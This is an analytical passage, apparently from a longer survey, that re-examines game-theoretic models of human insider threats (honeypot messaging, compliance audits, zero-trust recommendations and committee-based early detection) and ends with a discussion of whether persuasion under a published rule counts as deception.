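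The defender needs even fewer messages than this, because some optimal rule uses no more messages than there are states, however many types of insider there are. With two states, honeypot and real server, two messages are enough, because any point on the concave closure lies on a line between two points of the graph beneath it.

### When behaviour reveals motive

Huang and Zhu call two types *identifiable* at a posterior if they would act differently there. In the case study, the two types are identifiable at posteriors between 0.474 and 0.769. Only self-interested insiders enter nodes in that range, so the defender can infer from an alert there that the visitor is self-interested. Below 0.474 both types enter, and an alert leaves the probability that the visitor is malicious unchanged at 68 per cent. Above 0.769 neither type enters.

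No message can separate two types if one type's payoffs are a positive multiple of the other's, plus amounts that do not depend on the action, because the two always act alike. If the multiple is negative, they always act differently, except where both are indifferent.

The payoffs determine which type of insider enters in the identifying range. An insider who gains g from a real server and loses l in a honeypot has a threshold of g/(g + l). In the payroll example, the data thief had a higher threshold than his curious colleague, so after the error message the thief entered and the colleague stayed out. In the case study, the malicious insider gains slightly less from a real server than the self-interested one and loses more in a honeypot. The malicious insider therefore has the lower threshold, and only the self-interested insider enters in the identifying range.

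If the malicious insider gained more than 3.3 from a real server, instead of 0.9, he would have the higher threshold, and a honeypot could catch only malicious insiders. Huang and Zhu remark that a malicious insider may sit through a long login if the data are valuable enough, which fits a gain of 4 better than a gain of 0.9. The case study's order of thresholds is therefore not necessarily typical.

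### Which insiders messages can influence

An insider is *manageable* at a given prior if some message rule gives the defender a higher expected payoff than silence. Huang and Zhu prove a theorem about this for payoffs of the form

v(a, θ, ω) = ρ u(a, θ, ω) + k(θ, ω),

where v is the defender's payoff, u is the insider's and k does not depend on the action. The mix of types must also be the same in every state. If ρ is zero or negative, no message rule beats silence at any prior. If ρ is positive, full disclosure is best. It strictly beats silence as long as every state is possible and at least one type has no action that is best in all of them.

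The proof relies on the insider's best payoff being convex in his belief. His expected payoff from any one action is linear in his belief, and he picks the action with the highest payoff. The maximum of linear functions is convex, and it remains convex when averaged over types. Multiplying by ρ preserves convexity if ρ is positive and makes the function concave if ρ is negative. Adding k, which is linear in the belief, doesn't change this. As before, the defender gains nothing from sending messages if her payoff is concave. If it is convex, she does best by revealing the state, which moves the insider's belief to an extreme.

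In the 100-node network example, the colleague who needed the real servers and the intruder the defender hoped to catch illustrate these two cases. The theorem holds for any number of states, actions and types, and it shows that only the sign of ρ matters. Messages are as useless against an insider who gains 1 for every 100 the defender loses as against one who gains 1 for every 1.

For negative ρ, the published statement that every rule the insider would obey leaves the defender's payoff unchanged is slightly too strong, because an informative rule can lower it. If all insiders are malicious and 40 per cent of nodes are honeypots, she gets −0.14 per node by staying silent and −0.54 by labelling the nodes truthfully.

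The theorem requires the same ρ for every type. In the case study, ρ is 1 for self-interested insiders and −1 for malicious ones, so the theorem applies only if all insiders have the same motive. A malicious insider's payoffs may be only partly opposed to the defender's, in which case messages can sometimes persuade that insider.

### Revealing some of the honeypots

A mixed population of insiders calls for a compromise. Suppose a network has 60 honeypots and 40 real servers, and that, as in the case study, 32 per cent of insiders are self-interested and 68 per cent are malicious. If the defender sends no message, the malicious insiders stay out and the self-interested ones enter every node. A self-interested insider then gains 40 in real servers and loses 18 in honeypots, a net gain of 22. The defender's expected payoff is 0.32 × 22 = 7.04, or about 0.070 per node.

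The defender would like to spare the self-interested insider the 60 wasted visits to honeypots, but the malicious insider sees any message she sends. Suppose she openly marks 24 of the 60 honeypots. Neither insider enters those. The other 76 nodes include 36 honeypots, so the posterior probability that an unmarked node is a honeypot is 0.474, exactly the malicious insider's threshold. He is still willing to stay out, while the self-interested insider enters all 76 and avoids 24 wasted visits. The defender's payoff rises to about 0.093 per node.

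| Honeypots revealed | Honeypot share of the other nodes | From self-interested insiders | From malicious insiders | Total over 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 24 | 0.47 | 9.3 | 0 | 9.3 |
| 36 | 0.38 | 10.5 | −8.2 | 2.3 |
| 60 | 0 | 12.8 | −24.5 | −11.7 |

A small mistake does little harm here, whereas on the 100-node network five extra flags made the scheme fail. If the defender reveals 25 honeypots instead of 24, malicious insiders enter the other 75 nodes, but they expect to gain only 1 in total and her payoff falls only to 8.8. Ties do not matter either, because an insider who expects to gain nothing from entering also causes her no loss.

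This safety comes from the assumption that the thief gains exactly what the company loses. If the company lost 9 from each theft while the thief still gained 0.9, revealing 25 honeypots would leave the defender with a payoff of about −212. She would then want to reveal noticeably fewer than 24.

### Where messages cannot help

The defender's payoff from silence rises from −0.292 with no honeypots to 0.123 when the share of honeypots is 47.4 per cent, then falls to 0 at 76.9 per cent and stays there. The concave closure follows this curve up to its peak, then runs in a straight line to 0 at 100 per cent. No message rule therefore improves on silence when the share of honeypots is below 47.4 per cent.

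That conclusion depends on the mix of motives. As long as both types enter every node, revealing a honeypot saves the defender 0.3 if the visitor is self-interested and loses her a catch worth 1 if he is malicious. If q is the self-interested share, disclosure benefits the defender when 0.3q is greater than 1 − q, or q is above 1/1.3 (about 0.769). The self-interested insider's belief threshold is the same number only because both payoffs happen to be 1. The best rule then depends on the mix and on the share of honeypots as follows.

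| Self-interested share | Below 47.4% honeypots | Above 47.4% honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Below 76.9% | Say nothing | Reveal honeypots until they are 47.4% of the rest |
| Above 76.9% | Reveal them all | Reveal them all |

Huang and Zhu put the boundary at a self-interested share of 0.594 among insiders, which they call the motive threshold. The payoff table does not support this. If 70 per cent of insiders are self-interested and 30 per cent of nodes are honeypots, the defender gets 0.328 per node by staying silent and 0.301 by labelling nodes truthfully, and no other rule does better than silence.

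Their formula finds the self-interested share at which the first part of the graph is level, which is 0.594. Above that share, this part slopes downwards, but the graph slopes down more steeply after 47.4 per cent, so the bend is still concave and the defender still gains nothing from messages to the left of it. The 0.594 threshold instead determines whether to have honeypots at all, because above it the defender's payoff per node is greatest with none.

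### Choosing the share of honeypots

If the defender can set the true share freely and insiders know it, she does not need messages. Huang and Zhu call this the equivalence principle. The highest point of the concave closure is always on the graph, so she can set the share to that point and send no message. In the case study she would choose 47.4 per cent honeypots and get 0.123 per node. Huang and Zhu add that messages can still help when she can change the share only within limits.

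With these payoffs, removing honeypots can give the defender the same total payoff as revealing them, so the two tools are more closely linked than the principle suggests. Suppose the defender with 60 honeypots and 40 real servers removes 24 honeypots instead of revealing them. Insiders still face 36 honeypots and 40 real servers, so they act in the same way and her total is again 9.3. Her payoff per node rises from 0.093 to 0.123 only because there are now 76 nodes instead of 100.

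The same holds for every cell of the table of best rules. The defender either says nothing or reveals honeypots, and a honeypot that everyone recognises does no more than one she has switched off. A company with these payoffs and too many decoys could remove some instead of designing messages. The flags on the 100-node network had a different effect, because they protected individual real servers while the insider entered others.

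### Slower logins

The modulator changes payoffs instead of beliefs. Let φ be the cost of logging in to any node, honeypot or real. The thresholds become (1 − φ)/1.3 for self-interested insiders and (0.9 − φ)/1.9 for malicious ones, with anything below 0 or above 1 cut off there. (The paper mistakenly prints the malicious insider's formula for both, and Huang (2022), in *AI-Powered System-Scientific Defense for High-Confidence Cyber-Physical Systems*, corrects it.)

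Raising φ by 0.1 lowers the self-interested threshold by about 0.077 and the malicious one by 0.053. A slower login therefore narrows the range in which behaviour reveals motive, from 0.30 when φ is 0 to 0.17 when φ is 0.5. The range disappears when φ reaches 1.

A login cost φ can still help the defender where messages fail. With 20 per cent honeypots and no login cost, both types of insider enter every node and the defender gets −0.117 per node. If φ is between 0.52 and 0.74, malicious insiders stay out but self-interested ones still enter, and her payoff rises to 0.237.

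Huang and Zhu report a "win-win" when the login cost φ is between 0.5 and 0.74, with the defender and the self-interested insider both getting their highest payoffs. The range fits a network with 20 per cent honeypots, but the result appears to leave out the login cost. Once that is subtracted, the self-interested insider's payoff per node falls from 0.74 when φ is 0 to 0.22 when φ is 0.52, and to zero when φ is 0.74.

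The case study also sets γ to 0, so the delay does not lower the defender's payoff. In the general model γ cannot be negative, so the defender can gain from a charge but never lose from it. This assumption fits a fine better than a slow login, which wastes time the employer is paying for. If the company lost 0.52 each time a self-interested employee logged in, the defender's payoff would be about 0.07 instead of 0.237.

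A moderate login cost can also make messages useful. The insider bears the cost and the defender gains nothing from it, so their payoffs are no longer exactly opposed. At his new threshold he is indifferent between entering and staying out, but she strictly prefers him to stay out. Suppose φ is 0.3 and 20 of 100 nodes are honeypots. The malicious insider's threshold is now 0.316, so without a message the 20% share of honeypots is too low to keep him out. If the defender puts the same flag on all 20 honeypots and on 43 real servers, the posterior probability that a flagged node is a honeypot is 20/63, or about 0.317, and he avoids flagged nodes. Self-interested insiders still enter every node. The defender's payoff rises from −0.117 to about 0.010 per node.

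With all three tools, the defender can first choose the charge that gives her graph the highest peak, and then set the share of honeypots at that peak. Huang and Zhu call this the separation principle. Applied to the case study without limits, it gives the absurd answer that the defender should reward insiders with 1 for each login and run only honeypots. Malicious insiders would then be willing to enter a node they knew was a decoy, and the defender would get 0.584 per node.

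The answer is absurd because the payoff table includes only what happens when someone meets a node and omits the value of having real servers to work with. Before using the principle, a company would have to fix the number of real servers and limit how pleasant or unpleasant a login can be.

### The published gains

Huang and Zhu report that the best message rule raises the defender's payoff by 35.6 per cent on average. The average covers a uniform grid of cases in which the share of self-interested insiders and the share of honeypots each range from 0 to 100 per cent. Extreme cases, such as a network made up entirely of honeypots or a company whose insiders are all self-interested, therefore count as much as any other.

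The percentage compares average payoffs of about 0.086 per node without messages and 0.116 with them. More than half of the difference comes from populations in which over 76.9 per cent of insiders are self-interested, where the best rule is to label every node truthfully. When 32 per cent are self-interested, as in the case study, the average gain across all honeypot shares is 0.014 per node, about half the figure for the whole grid. The average payoff without messages is negative at that share of self-interested insiders, so a percentage gain would be meaningless.

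They also report that the payoff is 114 times higher with messages at one point, where all insiders are self-interested and the honeypot share is at their threshold. The ratio is this large because the payoff without messages is close to zero just below the threshold. Exactly at the threshold, that payoff is zero and the ratio is infinite. The published number matches the nearest point below the threshold on a grid of 100 values, 76/99, where the payoff is about 0.002 without messages and 0.232 with them. With steps of one hundredth, the nearest point is 0.76 and the payoff is 19 times higher, while steps of one thousandth make it 769 times higher. The gain is about 0.23 per node in every case, and the defender gets it by telling honest colleagues which servers are decoys.

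### Where the motive shares come from

The shares of 32 and 68 per cent come from the VERIS Community Database, a public collection of security incidents. Huang and Zhu class 12 per cent of insiders there as self-interested, 26 per cent as malicious and 62 per cent as unintentional. They leave out the unintentional group and rescale the other two to 32 per cent (12 out of 38) and 68 per cent (26 out of 38).

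Volunteers code the incidents from public sources, following the guidelines of the database (VCDB). According to Verizon, which supports the project, most cases are chosen at random from the candidates, with a preference for recent ones, but healthcare and "priority" incidents are added deliberately. Healthcare additions made up about a quarter of the cases listed for 2016 and 2017. The database is therefore not a random sample even of publicly known incidents.

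In Verizon's *Appendices* (2024), HALOCK Security Labs and the Center for Internet Security describe how they used about 7,500 of these records to estimate risk. They avoid the word "probability" for their scores because they assume that some incident will happen, rather than estimating how likely one is in a given period.

The game depends on the chance that a person deciding whether to enter a node is malicious. Most employees never cause an incident, so the malicious share of incidents is probably far too high an estimate of that chance. If fewer than 23 per cent of the people making that decision were malicious, the case study's payoffs would imply that the defender should reveal every honeypot.

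Figures for deliberate misuse alone suggest a malicious share well above 68 per cent. Verizon's *Privilege Misuse*, part of its 2024 report, lists money as a motive in 88 per cent of such breaches, espionage in 46 per cent, grudges in 6 per cent and ideology in 2 per cent. A breach can have several motives. By Huang and Zhu's classification, nearly all of those insiders are malicious. The best message rule would not change, because it is the same for every self-interested share below 76.9 per cent.

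### The insiders left out

The estimate that most insider incidents are unintentional has better support. *Verizon DBIR Compromised*, an article by the security professionals' association ASIS International, attributes 73 per cent of internal breaches in Verizon's 2024 report to errors. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) also attributes more breaches to errors than to misuse of privileges in each of the three years it compares. Errors accounted for 25 per cent of all breaches in the 2024 report, 12 per cent in the 2025 report and 8 per cent in the 2026 report, while misuse accounted for 8, 7 and 3 per cent.

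Leaving out unintentional insiders does not change which message rule is best if no message changes what they do, because they then contribute the same amount to the defender's payoff under every rule. But the gain is smaller when averaged over all insiders, because only 38 per cent of them respond. In the example with 60 honeypots, it falls from 0.023 to about 0.009 per node.

Leaving out unintentional insiders has a larger effect on the apparent value of a honeypot. Suppose that 100 insiders, in the database's proportions, each come across one honeypot when honeypots are too rare to deter anyone. If the 26 malicious and 12 self-interested insiders enter, the defender gains 26 from the malicious ones and loses 3.6 from the self-interested ones, or 0.3 each, for a net gain of 22.4. If the 62 unintentional insiders also enter and she loses 0.3 on each of them too, her net gain falls by 18.6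 to 3.8. This is close to the worst case, since many of them would never come near a decoy, but the extra loss reflects the alert fatigue that Huang and Zhu give as a reason for their model.

Unintentional insiders also make it harder to infer motive from behaviour. At a posterior between 0.474 and 0.769, malicious insiders stay out, so an alert is supposed to identify a self-interested employee. But if all the self-interested and unintentional insiders entered, 62 of the 74 visitors would be unintentional insiders who had paid no attention to the message.

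## Recommendations and audits for compliance with security policy

A security policy applies to every employee, whereas a honeypot affects only those who come across it. Complying takes time, because staff have to encrypt files, report suspicious emails or lock their screens. The company has to decide how far to believe employees who say they complied, and how much to tell staff about its audits.

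### When the employee sends the message

*Compliance signaling games* (Casey, Morales and colleagues, 2016) treats the first problem as a signalling game with the usual roles reversed. The employee, as sender, knows what he has done and what he intends, while the organisation, as receiver, sees only his signals.

Suppose an employee must tick a box to confirm that he has checked a file for customer data. Skipping the check saves him effort worth 2, but he loses 8 if an audit catches him. An audit costs the company 1 and prevents a loss of 5 if he skipped the check. He ticks the box whether or not he checked the file, so the company learns nothing from the tick.

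Everyone would skip the check if the company never audited, but auditing every form would serve no purpose because nobody would skip. In equilibrium the company audits a quarter of the forms, which makes skipping worth 2 − 0.25 × 8 = 0. A fifth of employees skip, which makes an audit worth 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 0. Doubling the penalty would still leave a fifth of employees skipping, because the company would audit half as often.

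The company would do better here too if it could commit to an audit rate. In equilibrium, its average cost is 1 per form. If it committed to auditing a quarter of the forms, and employees broke ties in its favour, nobody would skip and the average cost would fall to 0.25.

People who learn by trial and error may never settle at the equilibrium. When audits are frequent, employees learn to comply, so auditors find little and cut back. Employees then notice that they can safely ignore the policy, and the cycle starts again. Casey and colleagues simulate such dynamics with many employees who play the game repeatedly and adjust their behaviour. They vary the speed of learning, the penalties and the number of people in charge. They also study audits with a "trembling hand", where the organisation occasionally departs from its usual response at random.

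The simulated employees learned good responses to a fixed defence, even from limited experience. The results also suggested that an organisation could steer behaviour by adjusting some of the game's costs and benefits. Although these findings come from simulated agents, they give a reason to doubt that a fixed audit routine will keep working once staff know it.

*Compliance Control* (Casey, Zhu and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to steer a population towards compliance. The organisation first plants "honey objectives", tempting opportunities that it watches closely, to estimate how many people would exploit the organisation. It then makes small changes to incentives in whichever direction improves estimated compliance, a method called gradient ascent. In simulations, this could bring the population to a desirable equilibrium and hold it there, although behaviour in such systems tends to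 shift and can be chaotic. However, the organisation will underestimate how many people would exploit it if employees recognise the honey objectives and behave well only around them.

### The effort of complying

*Game-Theoretic Modeling and Analysis of Insider Compliance with Security Policy* (Moore, Ickes and colleagues, 2023) extends this work with a third player. An employee asks to do something, a reviewer decides whether to audit and approve the request, and an adjudicator decides whether to act on a violation. Some employees try to comply, some make mistakes, and some are ambivalent because a rule conflicts with another demand, such as a deadline, but none are malicious.

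In the model, each employee has a *compliance budget*, an idea from Beautement and Sasse. It is the amount of effort he is willing to put into security. Each burdensome rule uses up some of this budget, and once it is gone he is less likely to follow any rule that takes effort.

Moore and colleagues calibrate the model to Cram's 2019 meta-analysis of 95 studies of policy compliance. The table gives some of the correlations with compliance from that meta-analysis.

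| Factor | Correlation | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Personal norms and ethics | 0.58 | 20 |
| Effort required | −0.57 | 25 |
| Certainty of detection | 0.42 | 20 |
| Severity of punishment | 0.32 | 27 |
| Rewards | 0.09 | 10 |

Audit messages influence an employee's belief that he will be caught, which correlates moderately with compliance. The effort a rule demands has a stronger, negative correlation with compliance, and audit messages do not reduce that effort. But the figure for effort, −0.57, is unsettled. Regional figures range from −0.13 in Asia-Pacific to −0.90 in Europe, and their average, weighted by sample size, is only about −0.35. Because these are correlations, they do not show how much compliance would rise if a company simplified a rule.

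### Recommending an action before an unknown audit

Huang and Zhu return to persuasion in *ZETAR* (2022), short for zero-trust audit and recommendation. Zero trust is the principle that a system should not trust users merely because they are inside the network. The hidden state is how stringent the coming audit will be. The defender commits to a rule for recommending actions, and the insider follows a recommendation only if it meets his obedience constraint.

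In the paper's case study, the organisation is at high risk 20 per cent of the time. It makes its audit stringent with probability 0.8 when risk is high and 0.3 when risk is low. An insider who does not know the current risk therefore expects a stringent audit with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4. The penalty for a violation is 10.

To see how recommendations work with these audits, suppose that only a stringent audit detects violations, and that the time and effort of following a rule reduce an employee's payoff by 5. This number and the defender's payoffs below are invented for the example. The defender gains a little when a stringent audit catches a bad habit, and loses more when a violation goes unnoticed.

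| Audit | Employee complies | Employee skips the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stringent | Defender 0, employee −5 | Defender 1, employee −10 |
| Lenient | Defender 0, employee −5 | Defender −3, employee 0 |

If the employee expects a stringent audit with probability p, skipping lowers his payoff by 10p on average, and he skips when p is below 0.5. Without a message, p is 0.4, so he skips. His expected payoff is then −4, and the defender's is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4.

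Now let h be the probability that she recommends complying before a stringent audit, and x the probability that she does so before a lenient one. The employee obeys that recommendation if

0.4 × h × 5 − 0.6 × x × 5 ≥ 0.

With h = 1, this allows x to be as high as 2/3. At that value, she recommends compliance on 80 per cent of occasions, and half of those recommendations precede a stringent audit. Her payoff rises to −0.6 because the employee skips the rule only on the remaining 20 per cent of occasions, all before lenient audits. No company would tell staff to skip a security rule, so the other recommendation would presumably be silence.

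In the same example, if the company simplified the rule so that the effort of complying fell from 5 to 4, the employee's threshold would fall to 0.4 and he would be willing to comply every time, without any recommendations.

### Why obeying does not hurt the insider

*ZETAR* proves that recommendations an insider is willing to obey never lower his expected payoff. Without a recommendation, he takes the action that is best at his prior belief. The obedience constraint ensures that, after he updates his belief on a recommendation, the recommended action is at least as good for him as this default. Obeying is therefore at least as good on average as always taking the default. Because his posterior beliefs average to his prior, always taking the default has the same expected payoff as it did without recommendations.

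In the example, the insider's expected payoff is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4, the same as without messages. Huang and Zhu present the result as a benefit to insiders' satisfaction, but it shows only that the messages don't make insiders worse off.

The guarantee also holds only on average. On 40 per cent of occasions the employee complies before a lenient audit, when he would have faced no penalty for skipping the rule. The guarantee assumes that audits, penalties and effort stay the same when recommendations are introduced. If the company also raised the probability of a stringent audit from 0.4 to 0.5, the employee's expected payoff would fall from −4 to −5. He must also know the true audit probabilities and message rule, or he may obey recommendations that make him worse off.

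### Insiders who want the opposite

*ZETAR* divides insiders into three classes by how their ranking of the actions compares with the defender's. An *amenable* insider ranks the actions as the defender does, regardless of the audit. A *malicious* insider ranks them in the opposite order, and a *self-interested* insider agrees with the defender in some cases but not others. The classes in the duplicity game were instead based on motive.

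The employee in the example counts as malicious by this definition. He prefers to comply before a stringent audit, while the defender prefers to catch him. Before a lenient audit, he prefers to skip the rule, while she prefers that he comply. Yet he only wants to save time. The same is true of the insiders in *ZETAR*'s case study, who also rank the actions in the opposite order to the defender under each audit. The label is therefore a poor guide to whom a company should investigate.

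Such an insider can still be persuadable because a ranking of outcomes leaves out how much each side cares about them. By recommending compliance before stringent audits, the defender gives up catching violations, which is worth 1 to her each time. In return, she can prevent violations before lenient audits, each of which would have left her worse off by 3. Being spared a stringent audit is worth 5 to the employee, the same amount he gives up by complying before a lenient one.

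That trade disappears if the defender's payoff is always the employee's with the sign reversed. She would then get 4 without messages and 0.8 × 5 = 4 with the same recommendations. No recommendation rule can do better, because the employee is guaranteed that obeying never lowers his expected payoff, so it can never raise hers. This agrees with the manageability theorem for duplicity games.

Some insiders cannot be persuaded to comply because breaking the rule is worth more to them than avoiding the penalty. For example, an employee with a buyer for the data might gain 12 from breaking the rule. He would break it even if he were certain of a stringent audit and a penalty of 10.

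### Results of the case study

*ZETAR* reports that the best recommendations raise the defender's expected payoff from −0.64 to 0.73 when insiders are compliance-averse. The payoff stays at 1.8 when insiders are compliance-seeking, presumably because they comply without persuasion. If full compliance by the averse group would also be worth 1.8 to the defender, recommendations achieve about 56 per cent of the possible improvement.

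The payoffs used to calculate these figures are assumptions, as they were in the hospital audit study. The hospital study used real logs to show how many alerts arrive, but this one did not observe employees or use records. The gain depends on the chosen numbers, and a company would have to estimate its own.

A company would also have to consider what staff know about its current risk. Staff who have just received a phishing alert, for instance, might well infer that risk is high. In the example with an effort cost of 5, an employee who can tell when risk is high complies at those times anyway, because the probability of a stringent audit is then 0.8. When risk is low the probability is only 0.3, so the defender can get him to comply at most 60 per cent of the time. Overall he complies on at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68 per cent of occasions, instead of 80 per cent.

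### Learning what an insider will obey

A defender rarely knows how burdensome each employee finds a security rule. *ZETAR* shows how the defender can learn which recommendations an insider will obey if she tries different message rules and observes his responses.

Two properties keep the number of trials manageable. Whether an insider obeys a recommendation depends only on how often the defender makes it in each state, so she can study one recommendation at a time. The obedience constraints are also linear, so the rules he would obey form a convex set with flat sides, and she can locate each side from a few points on it instead of testing every rule.

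With two kinds of audit, one binary search per recommendation is enough. Suppose the defender always recommends complying before a stringent audit and wants to know how often she can also do so before a lenient one. The employee's limit is 2/3, but she does not know that. She proceeds as follows:

- She announces that she will recommend complying before 1/2 of lenient audits. When he receives the recommendation, he obeys, so his limit is at least 1/2.
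- She tries 3/4, halfway between 1/2 and 1. He disobeys, so the limit is below 3/4.
- She tries 5/8, halfway between 1/2 and 3/4. He obeys, so the limit is between 5/8 and 3/4.

*ZETAR* illustrates its search with the same fractions. Each trial halves the remaining interval, so ten trials narrow it to less than a thousandth of its original width. The defender should then use the highest rate at which the insider followed the recommendations, since a rate just above the insider's limit would make him ignore them.

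The search works only if the employee's limit stays constant. If his compliance budget runs down during a busy week, he may refuse a recommendation on Friday that he would have followed on Monday, and after one wrong answer early in the search, all later trials fall in the wrong half of the range.

### An insider who misleads the search

The method also assumes that each response is the insider's honest best response at that moment. An insider who understands the search can do better by pretending to be harder to persuade, because the defender will then send him fewer false recommendations.

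Suppose the employee acts as if his limit were 1/4. Over five trials, he disobeys at 1/2, obeys at 1/4, and disobeys at 3/8, 5/16 and 9/32. The next table compares the message rules the defender would adopt after five trials with this employee and after five with an honest one.

| | Honest | Pretending |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate he obeyed | 21/32 | 1/4 |
| How often he complies afterwards | 79% | 55% |
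| His payoff per decision | −3.97 | −2.75 |
| Defender's payoff per decision | −0.62 | −1.35 |

Pretending leaves him worse off at first, because he risks a stringent audit each time he disobeys. The four refusals lower his total payoff by about 6 compared with obeying. Afterwards he gains about 1.2 per decision, so he recovers the loss after five more decisions. The defender has lost nearly all the benefit of persuasion, since she would get −1.4 without any messages.

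If the insider exaggerated so far that his limit appeared to be below 2/9, the defender would conclude that recommendations were not worth making, and his payoff would return to −4. A spiteful insider could also mislead her in the other direction by obeying during the trials and ignoring the recommendations later. He would gain nothing compared with having no messages, but the defender's payoff would return to −1.4.

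The start-up that could lie about its product posed the same problem. A rule that made honesty worthwhile solved it but left the firm somewhat worse off. A defender with many similar employees can lose less by estimating one limit from all their responses and applying the same rule to everyone, so that no individual gains much by pretending. This works less well if the employees coordinate or their limits differ widely.

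### A committee that recommends interventions

Recommendations can also go to the people and programs that monitor insiders. In *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026), a platform coordinates a committee of "certifiers" (human reviewers or automated detectors). The aim is to intervene before a malicious user starts copying data out of the organisation.

A user in the model may be loyal, negligent, disgruntled or malicious, and this type can change over time. In each period the user acts, but the platform sees only traces such as logins, file access and emails. Each certifier then recommends no action, monitoring, escalation or suspension. The platform updates its belief that the user is malicious and combines the recommendations into one response.

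For moderate-risk cases, the platform takes the median recommendation. With 25 certifiers, that is the 13th in order of severity. If at most 12 certifiers are compromised, they cannot push the response outside the range of the honest recommendations, because at least one honest recommendation is no more severe than the median and at least one is no less severe. For high-risk cases, the platform takes the most severe recommendation, so a single certifier can cause a suspension.

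The equilibrium extends the obedience constraints of Bergemann and Morris over time. A "correlating device" privately recommends actions to both users and certifiers, and the equilibrium requires that nobody gain by deviating once and obeying from then on. The paper's definition has the device commit to a complete plan of recommendations in advance, so the commitment moves from the certifiers to the device, although according to the paper the certifiers are coordinated without commitment. The device also tailors its recommendations to each user's true loyalty, which is what the platform is trying to find out.

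The users are not fully rational, because they care more about today's payoff than later ones and feel losses more strongly than gains. The paper gives a range of penalties for which such users would still follow the recommendations. The penalty must be large enough to deter users from acting more aggressively than recommended, but small enough not to make them act more cautiously than recommended. Suppose that being more aggressive increases a user's current payoff by at most 2 and raises his risk of detection by at least 0.2, while being more cautious reduces his current payoff by at least 3 and lowers the risk by at most 0.1. If the choice has no effect on his future, any penalty between 2/0.2 = 10 and 3/0.1 = 30 works. If the choice could change his future payoff by 1 in either direction, the range narrows to between 15 and 20. However, the proof treats the penalty as a linear cost and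 leaves out the loss aversion included in the paper's definition of the user's payoff.

### How early the committee intervenes

The test uses CERT r6.2, a synthetic dataset from Carnegie Mellon University that covers January 2010 to June 2011. It has 4,000 users in each period, five of them malicious. The simulation lets users respond to the platform's interventions, and it compromises either three or nine of the 25 certifiers.

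If the platform intervenes when its belief that a user is malicious reaches 75 per cent, it catches 28.3 per cent of malicious users before they exfiltrate anything when three certifiers are compromised, and 17.5 per cent when nine are. The median rule limits how far compromised certifiers can distort a response, but they can still reduce detection considerably.

The two baselines do much worse at early warning. One is a transformer, a type of neural network, that learns from sequences of user activity. It misses every malicious user when three certifiers are compromised and 95 per cent of them when nine are. The other is a simplified version of a system that links related events on a network. It is fast, but on average it raises its alerts within about two hours of exfiltration, which is too close to give much warning.

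About 1.5 per cent of innocent users also receive an intervention. This is about 62 people, compared with an average of 1.4 malicious users caught in time. An organisation could accept this ratio if the intervention were extra logging, but hardly if it were suspension.

The paper also reports that its method detects malicious users 1.7 to 4.5 days earlier than a version with fully rational users. The next table gives the average number of days from the first exfiltration to the intervention when three certifiers are compromised.

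| Belief needed to intervene | Impulsive users | Rational users |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.55 | 2.46 |
| 85% | 1.73 | 5.02 |
| 90% | 2.88 | 7.13 |

All these averages are positive, so even the faster version typically intervenes after the theft has begun. The comparison also appears to change the simulated users, because the rational version removes their bias towards the present. If so, it shows that impulsive thieves are easier to catch than patient ones, not that a better model of impulsiveness catches the same thief sooner.

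A theorem in the paper bounds the expected time to detection, provided that a malicious user's behaviour keeps adding evidence against him. Moving from a prior of 0.125 per cent to the platform's threshold of 75 per cent requires an increase of about 7.8 in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If each day adds at least 1 on average and never changes the total by more than 2, the platform reaches its threshold within about 10 days on average. If each day adds only 0.1 on average, the bound rises to 98 days. The theorem does not guarantee that the platform will detect the user before he exfiltrates data.

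A patient insider can keep the daily evidence close to zero by taking little at a time. The paper acknowledges this but argues that documented insiders do not appear to behave that way. But documented insiders are mostly those who were caught, and a thief who took a few files a month for years would be less likely to be caught.

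## Whether persuasion under a known rule is deception

Half of the flags on the 100-node network mark real servers, and the insider knows this because he knows the rule. A short argument suggests that the defender is therefore not deceiving him:

- To deceive someone is to cause him, on purpose, to have a false belief.
- An insider who knows the share of honeypots and the message rule has beliefs that are correct on average, because of Bayes plausibility.
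- So a defender whose rule is known causes no false beliefs and deceives nobody.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the average to a single node. At each of the 30 real servers with a flag, the insider's probability that the server is real falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and he gives up a visit worth 1 to him. A medical test with a known rate of false positives also misleads some healthy patients, and few people would call it deceptive. But the defender adds false positives deliberately, while a doctor would eliminate them if she could.

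### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. A statement requires conventional signs, such as words. A real server that returns a honeypot's error message therefore makes no statement, so the defender who configured it has not lied, though she may have deceived. The entry gives the comparable example of someone who packs a bag, as if for a holiday, to catch a thief.

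A flag reading "honeypot" on a real server is a false statement. Under a published rule, however, the defender expects the insider to read it as "half of the servers flagged this way are honeypots" rather than believe it outright, much as a visitor takes "Madam is not at home" to mean that she does not want to see him. On the traditional definition of lying, this is closer to speaking in code than to lying.

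Silence can be a lie only if both sides have agreed what it means. The encyclopedia cites a prospective juror in California whom a court convicted of perjury for staying silent and not raising his hand when questioned. The published rule that every honeypot has a flag creates such an agreement. If the defender left a honeypot unflagged to trap someone, the missing flag would amount to a false statement.

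A person can deceive without lying, either by saying nothing or by using a true statement to mislead. Unlike lying, deception has to succeed. The traditional definition requires a false belief, and an insider who gives a flagged server a 50 per cent chance of being a honeypot arguably has none. This argument weakens if he needs to be more certain before he stays out. If he stayed out only when at least 95 per cent sure that a server was a honeypot, the defender could flag just one real server along with the 30 honeypots. The insider would then more or less believe that any given flagged server was a honeypot, and he would be wrong about the real one.

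A broader definition also counts preventing someone from acquiring a true belief as deception. This clearly covers the false flag, but it also covers hiding a newspaper to keep a person from reading about an earthquake. The encyclopedia reports the objection that this person is only ignorant of the earthquake, not mistaken about it. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* gives a middle position, that deliberately withholding information is deception if it leads the other person to a false conclusion. By that definition, a defender who says nothing about which nodes are decoys is not deceiving the insider as long as the insider knows that decoys exist.

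### Comparing a message with the alternatives

Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, replaces the question of whether a belief is false with a comparison. Let μₘ be the receiver's belief after message m, and let ω be the true state. Message m is deceptive in state ω if the sender had another message n, after which the receiver would have thought ω possible, such that

μₘ = p μₙ + (1 − p) ρ,

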